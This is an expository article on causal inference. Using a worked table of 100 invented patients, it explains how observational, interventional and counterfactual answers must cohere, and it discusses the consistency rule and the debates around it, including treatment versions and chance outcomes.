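# Coherence between observational, interventional and counterfactual answers from one model

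## Three kinds of causal question and one model that answers them all

In the theory of causation, a set of answers is coherent if at least one causal model would give all of them. Suppose someone asks how often people who take a certain medicine recover, how many people would recover if everyone took it, and whether a patient who went without it and stayed ill would have recovered with it. The three answers are probabilities of different things, so they can differ widely and all be correct. But probability theory and the logic of counterfactuals (statements about what would have happened had things gone differently) limit which values they can have together, so some combinations are contradictory whatever the medicine does.

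The theory comes from statistics, epidemiology and computer science, and much of it is decades older than the language models people now ask such questions. It is relevant to these models because they will readily answer all three questions about almost any medicine, and there is no record to check the last answer against.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into a "ladder of causation" with three levels: seeing, doing and imagining. In a medical example, X represents whether a patient takes a medicine (x) or goes without (x'), and Y represents whether the patient recovers (y) or stays ill (y').

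An example of a question about seeing is "What share of the people who take the medicine recover?" The answer is observational, meaning that it is a probability of what one finds when nobody changes anything, here P(y|x). It requires no causal knowledge. *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning* (Pearl, 2019) gives the example of shoppers who buy toothpaste being more likely to buy floss, which a shop can learn directly from its sales data.

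Questions about doing, such as what share of people would recover if everyone took the medicine, need an interventional answer, P(y_x), which many authors write P(y|do(x)). Past sales at a higher price are a poor guide to what would happen if a shop doubled its price now, because market conditions may have been quite different then.

Imagining starts from a known case. For example, a patient went without the medicine and stayed ill, and we ask whether she would have recovered with it. A counterfactual answer is the probability of what would have happened under one setting of X, given what did happen under another. Here it is P(y_x | x', y'), the probability that she would have recovered (y) with the medicine (x), given that she went without it (x') and stayed ill (y'). Courts routinely consider such questions. Pearl notes that a civil court holds a defendant responsible for an injury if,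 but for the defendant's action, the injury would more likely than not have been avoided.

Doing and imagining are easy to confuse because both involve changing X. In *Causal Inference*, Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) use a bet to show the difference. A player stands to win $10,000 for calling a coin flip correctly, but calls heads and loses. As a policy, calling heads is as good as calling tails, so the interventional effect of the choice is zero. But the counterfactual question holds fixed that this flip landed tails, so calling tails would have won this player $10,000.

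### One equation for each variable

A structural causal model is a set of equations, one for each variable, with a probability distribution over unobserved background conditions. For the medicine, two equations are enough:

X = f_X(U)

Y = f_Y(X, U)

U stands for everything that affects whether a person takes the medicine or recovers but that the model doesn't describe explicitly, such as how ill they were at the start, their genes, and whether they trust doctors. Given a value of U, the equations determine both whether the person takes the medicine and whether they recover. All the uncertainty is therefore in the distribution over U, and the observational probability of an event is the total probability of the values of U for which the equations produce that event.

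Intervening on X means replacing its equation with X = x while leaving the other equation and the distribution over U unchanged. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two dice, where X is their sum and Y their difference. The difference is zero with probability one in six. If an observer sees that the sum is 2, both dice must show 1, so the difference is zero. If the observer instead intervenes by reporting the sum as 2 whatever the dice show, the probability of a zero difference stays at one in six, because the report does not change the dice.

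We assume that an intervention leaves the other equations unchanged, which economists and statisticians call autonomy. This assumption can fail. For example, Wang and colleagues mention treatments that change how a patient behaves or how someone measures the outcome, so that Y no longer depends on X by the same rule.

Computing a counterfactual answer takes three steps, which Pearl calls abduction, action and prediction. Abduction uses the evidence about the case to update the distribution over the background conditions. Action changes X by replacing its equation. Prediction recomputes Y from the new equations and the updated distribution. *A Semantics for Counterfactuals in Quantum Causal Models* (2023) describes these steps in terms of time, as explaining the past, changing the course of history only as much as the supposition requires, and predicting what follows.

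The update is what separates this from an ordinary forecast. Balke and Pearl (2013), in *Counterfactual Probabilities*, give the example of Ann and Bob, who go to parties. Bob comes 90% of the time when Ann does, and stays away 90% of the time when she stays away. Suppose the only reason for the exceptions is that Bob is sometimes angry with Ann, and then does the opposite of whatever she does. Tonight neither of them is there. Would Bob have come if Ann had? An angry Bob would have turned up in her absence, so tonight's Bob is not angry. Send Ann to the party and he comes too, with probability 100% rather than 90%. (Had illness been the reason Bob sometimes missed Ann's parties, the answer would have stayed at 90%: seeing does not in general settle imagining.)

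One model can give answers that seem contradictory but are consistent. Bareinboim and colleagues build a model of a drug and survival in which a quarter of patients have a natural resistance to the disease. On the drug, every resistant patient lives and every other patient dies. Doctors prescribe it mainly to people with a symptom that only resistant patients show. Patients who take the drug therefore survive 74% of the time, compared with 32% for those who do not. But if everyone took it, 25% would survive, compared with 40% if no one did. Of the untreated patients who died, about 2% would have survived if they had taken the drug. All these figures follow from one distribution over background conditions.

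In the general case, *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) defines a model's counterfactual distribution as the joint distribution of what happens under every intervention at once, all sharing the same background. The interventional answers come from considering a single intervention and ignoring the rest, and the observational answers come from the intervention that changes nothing.

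### Potential outcomes and response types

Statisticians reached much the same ideas without the equations. Jerzy Neyman introduced potential outcomes in 1923 for randomized experiments, and Donald Rubin extended them in 1974 to studies in which nobody assigns the treatment. The potential outcome Y_x is the value Y would take in a given case if someone set X to x, and y_x is short for "Y_x = y". Each person has two potential outcomes, one with the medicine and one without. In a structural causal model, the equation for Y gives both outcomes for that person's background, one when X is set to x and the other when X is set to x'.

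Greenland and Robins (2009), in *Identifiability, exchangeability and confounding revisited*, describe the pair of outcomes as if it were a fact about the person from the start, like age. Taking the medicine only determines which of the two we see. No one ever sees both, which Paul Holland called the fundamental problem of causal inference. Some critics attacked the idea of outcomes that exist before anything happens. Greenland and Robins, who had used the idea since the 1980s, reply that these critics gave no real example of it misleading anyone. They add that each outcome can be a probability instead of a fixed value.

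With two possible values for each potential outcome, there are four possible pairs. A person's pair is their response type:

- *always*: recovers with the medicine or without it
- *helped*: recovers with it, not without it
- *harmed*: recovers without it, not with it
- *never*: recovers in neither case

Epidemiologists use different names for the corresponding types because their outcome is usually a disease. In 1986, Greenland and Robins called them doomed, susceptible-causative, susceptible-preventive and immune, according to *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective*.

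For these questions, four types summarize everything that could influence a recovery without losing any information. Balke and Pearl point out that however many factors U contains, each combination of them gives one rule for getting from X to Y, and only four such rules exist when X and Y have two values each. *Gateways to Tractability for Satisfiability in Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2025) applies the same idea more generally, pooling all the background conditions that lead to the same results under every intervention, which leaves all probabilities unchanged, including counterfactual ones. Besides the response type, the model only has to include whether the person takes the medicine when left to choose, so there are eight kinds of people.

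### A hundred people

Here are 100 invented people sorted into the eight kinds. Forty of them take the medicine of their own accord and sixty do not.

| Response type | Recovers with it | Recovers without it | Takers | Non-takers | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | yes | yes | 10 | 24 | 34 |
| Helped | yes | no | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Harmed | no | yes | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Never | no | no | 10 | 18 | 28 |
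| Total | | | 40 | 60 | 100 |

This table is a complete structural causal model. For a person drawn at random, the background condition U is the cell they come from. The column determines X, and the row and X together determine Y. We can then answer every question by adding up cells.

| Question | Notation | People counted | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes it and recovers | P(x,y) | 10 + 18 | 0.28 |
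| Takes it and stays ill | P(x,y') | 2 + 10 | 0.12 |
| Goes without and recovers | P(x',y) | 24 + 6 | 0.30 |
| Goes without and stays ill | P(x',y') | 12 + 18 | 0.30 |
| Recovers, among takers | P(y\|x) | 28 of 40 | 0.70 |
| Recovers, among non-takers | P(y\|x') | 30 of 60 | 0.50 |
| Would recover if everyone took it | P(y_x) | 34 + 30 | 0.64 |
| Would recover if no one took it | P(y_x') | 34 + 8 | 0.42 |
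| Went without and stayed ill, but would have recovered with it | P(y_x \| x', y') | 12 of 30 | 0.40 |

The last row shows the three steps. The evidence (no medicine, no recovery) leaves 30 people, 12 *helped* and 18 *never*. If all 30 are given the medicine, the 12 *helped* people recover.

Takers recover 70% of the time, but only 64% of people would recover if everyone took the medicine. The two groups differ in make-up, because the medicine helps 18 of the 40 takers (45%) and only 12 of the 60 non-takers (20%). If the non-takers all took it, 36 of the 60 (60%) would recover, which brings the overall rate below 70%. Epidemiologists use the term confounding for such differences between people who take a treatment and people who don't.

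Some questions can be classed as either interventional or counterfactual. Of the 40 takers, how many would have recovered without the medicine? The table gives 10 *always* and 2 *harmed*, so P(y_x'|x) is 12 of 40, or 0.30. Pearl's convention makes this a counterfactual answer because it combines what people actually did with what would have happened had they done otherwise. Wu and Wang (2026), in *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy*, would class it as interventional. Their test is whether a question needs only the separate distribution of each potential outcome or also how the two outcomes go together in the same person, and this one needs only the distribution of Y_x' among takers. The choice of convention changes no number, and Pearl's is the one that matches the definition of a counterfactual answer above.

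No researcher could fill in such a table from data, because a person's response type is unobservable, as Suzuki, Mitsuhashi and colleagues (2013) stress in *A counterfactual approach to bias and effect modification*. Researchers can still write the frequencies they observe in terms of the types. Ordinary records would show the totals 28, 12, 30 and 30. A large, well-run randomized trial on the same population would add the 0.64 and the 0.42. Neither would reveal that the 30 people who were untreated and still ill split into 12 and 18.

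### What makes a set of answers coherent

A set of answers is coherent if one structural causal model yields all of them. Logicians study this as satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any model makes a given list of statements true, and *From Probability to Counterfactuals* (2024) treats it for statements from all three rungs of the ladder. When X and Y each take two values, the answers are coherent if someone can fill the eight cells with non-negative numbers that add up to 1 and produce every answer as stated.

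The nine answers above are coherent, since the table produces them all. They would not be coherent if the last were 0.10 instead of 0.40 and the other eight stayed the same. If everyone took the medicine, 64 people would recover. These include the 28 takers who recovered, but not the 12 who stayed ill despite taking it. At most 30 more can come from the non-takers who recovered without it, which makes 58. At least 6 must therefore come from the 30 non-takers who stayed ill, so the last answer must be at least 6 in 30, or 0.20. No way of filling in the table's cells can give 0.10 along with the other eight answers.

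That argument used no pharmacology and no knowledge of who belongs to which type, so it would also hold if X were a tax cut. Coherence is a modest standard, because many models may fit the same answers, and a person whose beliefs about the medicine were consistent but thoroughly mistaken would meet it.

Coherence is still worth checking because counterfactual answers have no direct test. Researchers can test an observational answer against good records and an interventional one with a trial. But as Pearl puts it, they cannot take people who were treated with a drug and run the experiment again without it, and in the survival example of Bareinboim and colleagues, the patients in question are dead. If a language model gives a 0.10 chance that an untreated patient who is still ill would have recovered with the medicine, nobody can look up the true figure. But one can ask the model for the other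 eight answers, or take them from records and a trial, and check whether 0.10 is consistent with them.

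## The consistency rule: when the supposed condition is the actual one

The argument that ruled out 0.10 implicitly assumed that making everyone take the medicine changes nothing for the people who take it anyway. That is why the count of people who would recover if everyone took the medicine included the 28 takers who recovered and left out the 12 takers who stayed ill.

The consistency rule states this for a single case. Let u be one person's background conditions, X(u) what that person in fact does about the medicine, and Y(u) what in fact happens to them. Y_x(u) is what would happen to them if someone set X to x. Then:

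if X(u) = x, then Y_x(u) = Y(u)

Hernán and Robins (2024), in *Causal Inference: What If*, give the example of Zeus, who receives a heart transplant and dies five days later. To know whether the transplant killed him, we would have to know what would have happened without it, which we can't observe. But we already know his potential outcome with the transplant, because he had it and died.

The name comes from the epidemiologist James Robins. It is a little unfortunate, because statisticians also use "consistent" in a different sense, for an estimator that approaches the true value as the sample grows. The rule is narrower than coherence because it is one of several laws that a coherent set of answers has to obey.

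### Deriving the rule from equations

The consistency rule takes two lines to prove in the two-equation model of the medicine. The proof starts with a person whose background conditions u lead them to take the medicine, so that X(u) = x.

Left alone: Y(u) = f_Y(X(u), u) = f_Y(x, u)

With X set to x: Y_x(u) = f_Y(x, u)

The intervention replaces the equation for X with one that gives this person the same value as before. The equation for Y depends on whether she takes the medicine but not on why, so she has the same outcome whether she takes it because she trusts her doctor or because a nurse insists.

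For models with more variables, Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of causation*, obtain the rule from a more general one. They list two properties of counterfactuals in any structural causal model without feedback:

- *Effectiveness*: Y_yw(u) = y. If someone sets Y to y, then Y is y, whatever they do to another variable W.
- *Composition*: if W_x(u) = w, then Y_xw(u) = Y_x(u). Once someone has set X to x, also setting W to the value it would have had anyway makes no difference to Y.

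Suppose the medicine would break a certain patient's fever. By composition, giving her the medicine and separately forcing her fever to break has the same result as giving her the medicine alone.

The proof of composition starts with the values that all the variables have after someone sets X to x, in the case where W equals w. These values still satisfy every equation after the equation for W is replaced with W = w, since W already equals w and no other equation has changed. Without feedback, the equations have only one solution for each u, so Y keeps the same value.

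According to the consistency rule, if X takes the value x without any intervention, then setting X to x changes nothing. The rule is the special case of composition with no initial intervention, and *Comparing Causal Frameworks* (Ibeling and Icard, 2023) describes it that way.

The proof requires a single solution, which some models with feedback also have. Halpern (2000), in *Axiomatizing Causal Reasoning*, gives the equations X = Y and Y = −X, where each variable can be −1, 0 or 1. Without intervention, the only solution is for both variables to be 0. Setting X to 1 makes Y equal −1, but setting X to 0, its existing value, leaves Y at 0, as the consistency rule requires. Other feedback models have several solutions or none, so Y may have no unique value in a given case.

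Tian and Pearl report that effectiveness and composition are enough to derive every property of counterfactuals in models without feedback. Halpern found problems in the original proof, by David Galles and Pearl, and gave a complete list of axioms. To effectiveness and composition, it adds ordinary propositional logic, the requirement that each variable have exactly one of its possible values, and an axiom that excludes feedback. If no model without feedback fits a set of claims about what would happen in one case, someone checking answers can use these axioms to derive a contradiction from the claims.

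### Deriving it from possible worlds

Philosophers arrived at the same rule by thinking about the word "if". Stalnaker (1968), in *A Theory of Conditionals*, starts from Frank Ramsey's suggestion that to decide whether you believe "if A, then B", you add A to your beliefs, make whatever adjustments this requires, and see whether you then believe B. In Stalnaker's example, an opinion survey includes the statement that if the Chinese enter the Vietnam War, the United States will use nuclear weapons. A respondent who already believes that the Chinese will enter has nothing to add or adjust, so their opinion of the statement is just their opinion of whether the United States will use nuclear weapons.

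Stalnaker then turns this account of belief into an account of truth. "If A were true, B would be true" holds if B is true in a selected possible world, one where A is true and which otherwise differs as little as possible from the actual world. If A is already true, the selected world has to be the actual one, because no other world resembles the actual world as much as it resembles itself. David Lewis, in *Counterfactuals and Comparative Possibility* (1973), allows several worlds to tie for closest, but he too makes every world closest to itself, with no ties, a condition he calls centering.

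The consistency rule follows immediately. If a patient took the medicine, the closest world in which she takes it is this one, so "if she had taken the medicine, she would have recovered" is true if she recovered and false if she didn't. Gibbard and Harper (1976), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, gave an early formal statement of the rule in the course of work on decision theory. With A > S standing for "if A were true, S would be true", it reads:

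A ⇒ (S ⇔ (A > S))

In *From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures*, Halpern (2011) lists the same formula as an axiom and points out that it distinguishes counterfactuals from statements about what is normal. If a patient took the medicine and recovered, it is true that she would recover if she took it, but it doesn't follow that people normally recover when they take it. Halpern also proves that causal models without feedback correspond exactly to a subclass of Lewis's structures, for statements that suppose specific values for specific variables.

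The formula combines two principles, and philosophers have argued about both. Modus ponens lets us infer S from A and A > S. "And-to-If" lets us infer A > S from A and S. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles* gives an example that makes And-to-If look doubtful. Someone flipped a fair coin and it landed heads, so if someone had flipped the coin, it would have landed heads. That sounds wrong, and Jonathan Bennett was among those who proposed weakening the centering condition to avoid it. Lewis and Stalnaker thought the inference was valid but odd to say. Another example supports them. Suppose a friend tells you that you would win if you bet on heads. If you then bet and the coin lands heads, the friend seems entitled to say, "See, I was right!"

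This dispute doesn't arise for structural causal models, where Y_x(u) has exactly one value. Suppose a patient took the medicine and recovered, but the model gave "stays ill" as her outcome with the medicine. Modus ponens would then imply that she stayed ill, which she didn't. So anyone who accepts modus ponens and that each case has one definite outcome must also accept And-to-If.

Modus ponens can fail when a counterfactual contains another counterfactual. In an example by Briggs, a captain orders a loyal and accurate soldier to shoot a prisoner, and the prisoner dies. It seems true that if the soldier had shot, the prisoner would have died even if the captain hadn't given the order. The soldier did shoot, so modus ponens implies that the prisoner would have died without the order. But without the order, the soldier wouldn't have shot and the prisoner would have lived. A structural model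 explains the failure, because the premise fixes both the shot and the order, while the conclusion fixes only the order and lets the soldier respond to it. Test questions should therefore apply the consistency rule only to plain outcomes, such as whether the prisoner died, and not to outcomes that are themselves counterfactuals.

### Potential outcomes and the link to data

The potential-outcome framework has no equations or possible worlds from which to derive the rule. It starts with each person's two potential outcomes, written here as Y_1 (with the medicine) and Y_0 (without it). If x is 1 for people who take the medicine and 0 for people who don't, and Y is 1 for recovery and 0 for staying ill, the consistency rule becomes:

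Y = xY_1 + (1 − x)Y_0

For a taker, the second term is zero and Y = Y_1. For a non-taker, the first term is zero and Y = Y_0.

This equation is the only connection between the potential outcomes and anything a researcher can record. Without it, a table of potential outcomes could list all 100 people as staying ill with the medicine, even though records show that 28 takers recovered, without breaking any other rule of the framework. *A clarification on the links between potential outcomes and do-interventions* (2023) therefore makes the rule part of the definition of a potential-outcome model. Researchers disagree about its status in practice. Pearl calls it a theorem in *On the Consistency Rule in Causal Inference*, while *Sensitivity Analysis of the Consistency Assumption* (2025) treats it as an assumption that often fails.

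Potential-outcome models can obey the consistency rule and still violate the more general composition axiom. Ibeling and Icard show that a structural causal model can represent a potential-outcome model only if the potential-outcome model can be extended to cover every intervention without violating composition or a related axiom called reversibility. Someone who assumes only consistency can still compare what happened to people who took a medicine with what would have happened to them with the medicine. But they can't call it a contradiction if the medicine would break a patient's fever and the patient would recover with the medicine alone, but not with the medicine and the fever fixed as broken.

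### From one case to a probability

Since the rule holds for every person who takes the medicine, it also holds for proportions of them. Let Z be any other facts about a person, such as their age. Some people take the medicine, have Z = z, and would recover with the medicine. Some people take the medicine, have Z = z, and do recover. By the consistency rule, these are the same people, so:

P(Y_x = y, X = x, Z = z) = P(Y = y, X = x, Z = z)

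As long as there are some takers with Z = z, we can divide both sides by P(X = x, Z = z):

P(Y_x = y | X = x, Z = z) = P(Y = y | X = x, Z = z)

The left side is a probability about a supposition, and the right side is an ordinary conditional probability that anyone can calculate from good records. This doesn't require a trial, knowledge of why people take the medicine, or similarity between the takers and the non-takers.

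Of the 40 takers among the hundred people, 10 are *always* and 18 are *helped*, so 28 would recover with the medicine. The records also show 28 of the 40 takers recovering, a rate of 0.70. Of the 60 non-takers, 24 are *always* and 6 are *harmed*, so 30 would recover without the medicine, which matches the 0.50 in the records. The rule also applies within subgroups. If 15 of the takers were over 65 and 6 of those recovered, an older taker's chance of recovering with the medicine would have to be 6 in 15, or 0.40.

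The facts in Z can even include the outcome. If we already know that a person took the medicine and recovered, the equation becomes:

P(y_x | x, y) = 1

If a person took the medicine and stayed ill, the probability that they would have recovered with it is 0. No evidence about the medicine could justify an answer between 0 and 1.

*Distribution-consistency Structural Causal Models* (2024) proposes a framework in which the consistency rule fails, because the observed outcome is only one draw from the outcomes the person could have had under the same treatment. Hernán and Robins also consider outcomes that depend partly on chance, such as when Zeus has a 90% chance of dying after a transplant. If Zeus died and "what would have happened" means drawing again, he might have survived the same transplant, and his probability of death is 0.9. In the standard framework, the probability is 1 because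 we keep the draw that occurred.

In the rival framework, the takers' recovery rate would still be 0.70, because a new draw for each of them has the same distribution as the old one. How one reads the supposition therefore matters less when comparing groups than when comparing outcomes for an individual whose actual outcome is known. A tester who wants the answer 1 should make clear that everything about the case stays as it was, including luck.

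### The takers and everyone else

The consistency rule equates P(y_x | x) with P(y|x). The left side must keep its condition on x, because P(y_x | x) is about the 40 people who took the medicine, while P(y_x) is about all 100 people, including 60 for whom taking it would be a change. The rule gives no information about what the medicine would do for those 60, so it does not imply that P(y_x) = P(y|x).

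So P(y_x) can be 0.64 in the example while the rate among takers is 0.70, even though the consistency rule holds for all 100 people. The rule also holds for every patient in the drug model of Bareinboim and colleagues, where the gap between the two quantities is much wider.

If a coin flip had decided who took the medicine in a very large population, the takers and non-takers would have the same mix of response types, so P(y_x) would equal P(y|x). This equality depends on how people came to take the medicine, so we can't derive it from logic alone.

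We can use the rule as a check by asking for the same quantity twice, once as a fact and once under a supposition. It helps to word the supposition so that the second answer isn't a word-for-word repetition of the first. In the table, the supposition is a law that either makes everyone take the medicine or makes it unavailable, and changes nothing else.

| Question about the facts | Question with a supposition | Correct answers | If the two answers differ |
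|---|---|---|---|
| This patient took the medicine. Did she recover? | Would she have recovered if the law had made her take it? | The same | Contradiction |
| What share of takers recover? | If everyone had to take it, what share of the people who take it now would recover? | 0.70 and 0.70 | Contradiction |
| What share of takers over 65 recover? | If everyone had to take it, what share of the over-65s who take it now would recover? | 0.40 and 0.40 | Contradiction |
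| What share of non-takers recover? | If no one could get it, what share of the people who go without it now would recover? | 0.50 and 0.50 | Contradiction |
| What share of takers recover? | If everyone had to take it, what share of all people would recover? | 0.70 and 0.64 | Confounding |
| What share of non-takers recover? | If no one could get it, what share of all people would recover? | 0.50 and 0.42 | Confounding |

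Composition and effectiveness give pairs of this kind too. If the medicine would break a patient's fever, then "Would she recover with the medicine?" and "Would she recover with the medicine if we also made her fever break?" must have the same answer. If a law required everyone to take the medicine and everyone obeyed, the share of people taking it would have to be 1.

Mixing up the takers with the whole population can lead to two mistakes, only one of which is a contradiction. Suppose a language model answers that 70% of takers recover, but that 64% of those same takers would recover if everyone had to take the medicine. No causal model gives both answers, so we can tell without any data that at least one is wrong. Suppose instead it answers that 70% of takers recover and that 70% of the whole population would recover if everyone had to take the medicine. These answers are coherent, but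 the second is wrong in the example. Together they imply that 42 of the 60 non-takers would recover with the medicine, when the true number is 36, and we would need a trial to find that out.

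## Cases where the consistency rule seems to fail

Many epidemiologists regard the consistency rule as a claim about the world that could be false. For example, people sometimes skip doses of a medicine when they take it at home, but not when they take it in front of a nurse.

### Different versions of one treatment

Suppose the 40 takers among the hundred people take their medicine at home, where 28 of them recover. If a law made everyone take it at a clinic instead, 34 of the same 40 would recover. Their recovery rate is 0.70 at home and would be 0.85 under the law, and both figures are correct.

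The effect of a treatment can also depend on whether people chose it. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* gives the example of starting to breastfeed. Mothers who start by choice may continue for longer, or use the bottle less, than mothers who start because of an intervention, so the two groups' babies may differ in weight at three months.

Statisticians usually exclude such cases by assumption. Donald Rubin's "stable unit treatment value assumption" requires that one person's treatment not affect another person's outcome, and that no treatment come in several versions with different outcomes. VanderWeele and Hernán (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, point out that the second requirement includes the consistency rule. In separate 2009 papers, Stephen Cole and Constantine Frangakis, and Tyler VanderWeele, concluded that the rule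 is an assumption and that it excludes any side effects of the treatment on the outcome.

VanderWeele separated two ideas that the consistency rule combines. Let Y_x,k(u) be the outcome person u would have if they took the medicine in version k, such as at home or at a clinic.

- *Treatment-variation irrelevance*: Y_x,k(u) = Y_x,k*(u) for any two versions k and k*
- *Consistency*: if X(u) = x and the person's version is in fact k, then Y_x,k(u) = Y(u)

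In the example, treatment-variation irrelevance is false, because some people would recover at the clinic but not at home. Consistency is still true, because if the law made people take the medicine at home, exactly as they do now, 28 of the 40 takers would recover.

The meaning of "if everyone took it" remains unclear when nobody mentions a version. VanderWeele and Hernán discuss surgery, where the version is the surgeon. They define a person's outcome with surgery as the outcome with whichever surgeon that person would have had. For someone who had surgery, this is the surgeon who operated, so the original rule holds again. For someone who didn't, the definition also requires assuming who would have operated. The definition still suits real decisions, such as a health service's choice between surgery and radiation for cancer. The service can't have its best surgeon do every operation, so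 it needs to know how patients would fare with the surgeons they would actually get.

Pearl replied to the 2009 papers in *On the Consistency Rule in Causal Inference*. He agrees that versions of a treatment can have side effects, but he doesn't think this threatens the consistency rule, because he regards the rule as a theorem in the logic of counterfactuals. He wants researchers to include the side effects explicitly in their models.

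Suppose someone paints a room red with paint that gives off a toxic vapour, and a woman in the room gets a headache. In the model, painting turns the wall red and releases the vapour, the vapour causes headaches, and the colour has no effect on anyone. If we set the wall's colour to red, which it already is, the vapour is still there and she still has a headache, as the consistency rule requires. In a white room, setting the colour to red would give her no headache, but painting the wall red would. Setting the colour and painting the wall are different suppositions, so their answers can differ without contradiction.

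The same reasoning applies to the medicine. If someone already takes it, she still takes it at home and skips doses after X is set to x. The law in the example changes both whether and where people take the medicine, so the rule doesn't imply that the law's result will match the records.

This reply protects the logic but leaves researchers with a practical problem, because real trials and laws always use some particular version. *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* warns that without consistency, one is "comparing different treatments under the same label". A mismatch between versions can change which answers are coherent. The earlier argument against an answer of 0.10 for the untreated patients who stayed ill counted 28 recoveries among the takers. If the total of 64 recoveries came from a trial at a clinic, where 34 of the takers would recover, the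 other 30 recoveries could all come from non-takers who recovered anyway, and 0.10 would be coherent. No theorem can guarantee that the versions match or that the difference doesn't matter, so anyone who combines records with a trial has to assume one or the other.

### Suppositions that don't specify a method

It is harder to settle whether the consistency rule holds when the cause is a condition like obesity, which nobody can change directly. Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman argued in 2008 that studies of obesity and mortality violate consistency. Diet and exercise could bring a person to the same body mass index but lead to different risks of death, so Hernán and Taubman considered the effect of obesity undefined until someone specifies how a person's weight would change.

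Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, answers that the supposition is about obesity, not the means of changing it. He imagines "Lady Nature" altering a person's fat while leaving everything else in place, including how the body responds to fat. He compares this with smoking, which researchers might have to study by varying cigarette advertising. They still want to know what smoking does, because that is a biological fact that holds even where people respond differently to advertisements. Similarly, no one can change a tyre's pressure without changing its volume, temperature or amount of gas, but we still talk about how tyre pressure affects the ride.

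In an appendix to *On well-defined hypothetical interventions in the potential outcomes framework* (2018), VanderWeele proposes that a supposition is well defined for a person if, together with the state of the universe and the laws of nature, it determines a single outcome or a single probability distribution over outcomes. "The patient took pill A rather than pill B" usually passes this test, since it's easy to imagine everything else staying the same. "The temperature in this town was 40 degrees rather than 30" may fail, because the wind, the air pressure and the temperature in neighbouring towns might also have to be different, and they could differ in many ways. Suppositions about human actions can also fail, as "took pill A" does if it matters whether the patient takes the pill in the morning or the evening.

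Pearl would change only the temperature and keep the wind and air pressure as they are. This gives a definite answer, but possibly not to the question the person meant to ask, since a town 10 degrees hotter than its surroundings with the same wind and air pressure would be strange. Dong, in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, requires both that the effect of interest be well defined and that the intervention be a suitable means of identifying it.

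How X is set matters less to the consistency rule than this debate suggests, because the rule applies only to people for whom X is already x. An obese person doesn't need to do anything to become obese, so there is no method whose side effects could change the outcome. The ambiguity arises when we ask how long the same person would have lived at a normal weight, which the consistency rule doesn't answer under any view in the debate.

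*Sensitivity Analysis of the Consistency Assumption* tries to measure how much hidden versions of a treatment can distort an estimate, using invented data about golfers on a short hole. Of those who use a putter for their second shot, 10% finish the hole in two shots or fewer, compared with 1% of those who use an iron. Better golfers are more likely to be putting by then, but under the paper's assumptions this still leaves a difference of at least 5 percentage points. The paper then treats the position of the ball after the first shot as a version of the treatment. Golfers mostly putt when the ball is already on the green, where a putter is most useful. This could plausibly account for the remaining 5 points, so putting may not cause low scores at all.

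In a structural causal model, the ball's position would be an ordinary confounder, since it affects both the choice of club and the score. Someone who putted from a metre away and holed the ball would also have holed it if a friend had insisted on the putter. The same facts can therefore count as a failure of consistency or as confounding, depending on how a researcher sets up the variables, and the rule holds when they count as confounding.

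Applied researchers often work without a complete description of the treatment. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* requires only that differences between versions of the treatment not change the effect in any way that matters. Even this condition can be hard to meet. The paper *Target trial emulation shows that supported causal effects of religious attendance on well-being are selective* cautions that averaging over different traditions, congregation sizes and styles of ritual makes an estimate hard to interpret, even if it is unbiased.

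### Wording the questions so that the treatment stays the same

Suppose a language model answers that 70% of people who take a medicine recover, but that 85% of those same people would recover if everyone had to take it. If both questions are about the same treatment, the answers contradict each other. But the second answer may be based on a law that also provides clinics and nurses, in which case the answers are about different treatments and could both be correct.

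The easiest remedy is to specify the version in the second question: "Suppose a law required everyone to take the medicine, and the people who take it now went on taking it at home exactly as they do today." If the mismatch persists, a difference in versions no longer explains it. The tester should specify the version before seeing any answers, because for almost any mismatch one can later think of a version that would explain it. It also helps to ask about broad outcomes. VanderWeele notes that a supposition may be too vague to determine someone's exact blood pressure but precise enough to determine whether it is above 130.

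Questions about going without a treatment may need less careful wording. *Estimating conditional survival benefit for the allocation of scarce resources* points out that "a transplant" covers many treatments because donated livers differ in quality, whereas "no transplant" has only one version. This won't be true of every treatment, because some people might take a different medicine if theirs became unavailable, and the tester would have to exclude that explicitly.

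### Outcomes that depend on chance

The case where someone tossed a coin and it landed heads raises a different kind of problem, because it is clear what the treatment was. And-to-If, the inference from "A and C" to "if A, then C", implies that if someone had tossed the coin, it would have landed heads.

People who reject And-to-If usually rely on the word "might". Suppose a coin was tossed and landed heads. The coin was fair, so if someone had tossed it, it might have landed tails. But then it seems wrong to say that it *would* have landed heads. So the premises of And-to-If are true here and its conclusion is false.

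Lewis's answer was that "might" has two meanings. "It might have landed tails" can mean that there would have been some chance of tails. This is true, but it is compatible with the coin landing heads, just as the actual toss had a chance of tails and still landed heads. The sentence can also mean "it is not the case that it would have landed heads". That contradicts the conclusion, but someone who accepts And-to-If has no reason to think it is true.

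An example from the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser also favours the inference. You decline to bet on a coin toss, and the coin lands heads. It seems true that if you had bet on heads, you would have won. This supposition changes what you did, but we still hold the result of the toss fixed because the bet doesn't influence the coin. It would then be odd to let the result vary under a supposition that changes nothing.

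The remaining disagreement is mostly about what we want "would" to mean. Someone who uses "if the coin were tossed" to ask about tosses in general will want the answer "heads, half the time". That is a sensible question, but it is interventional, and the consistency rule applies to a case whose outcome we already know.

Chance causes a more technical problem in causal models. The three steps of abduction, action and prediction work when all the uncertainty is in the background conditions U. *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks* (Galhotra and Halpern, 2024) describes what goes wrong when some of the uncertainty is in the mechanisms instead. Its example amounts to a coin with fixed background conditions and a one-half chance of heads. We see the coin land heads, then ask how likely it is that it landed heads.

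1. Abduction: update the background conditions. They were certain already, so nothing changes.
2. Action: there is no intervention, so nothing changes here either.
3. Prediction: run the mechanism again. It gives heads with probability one-half.

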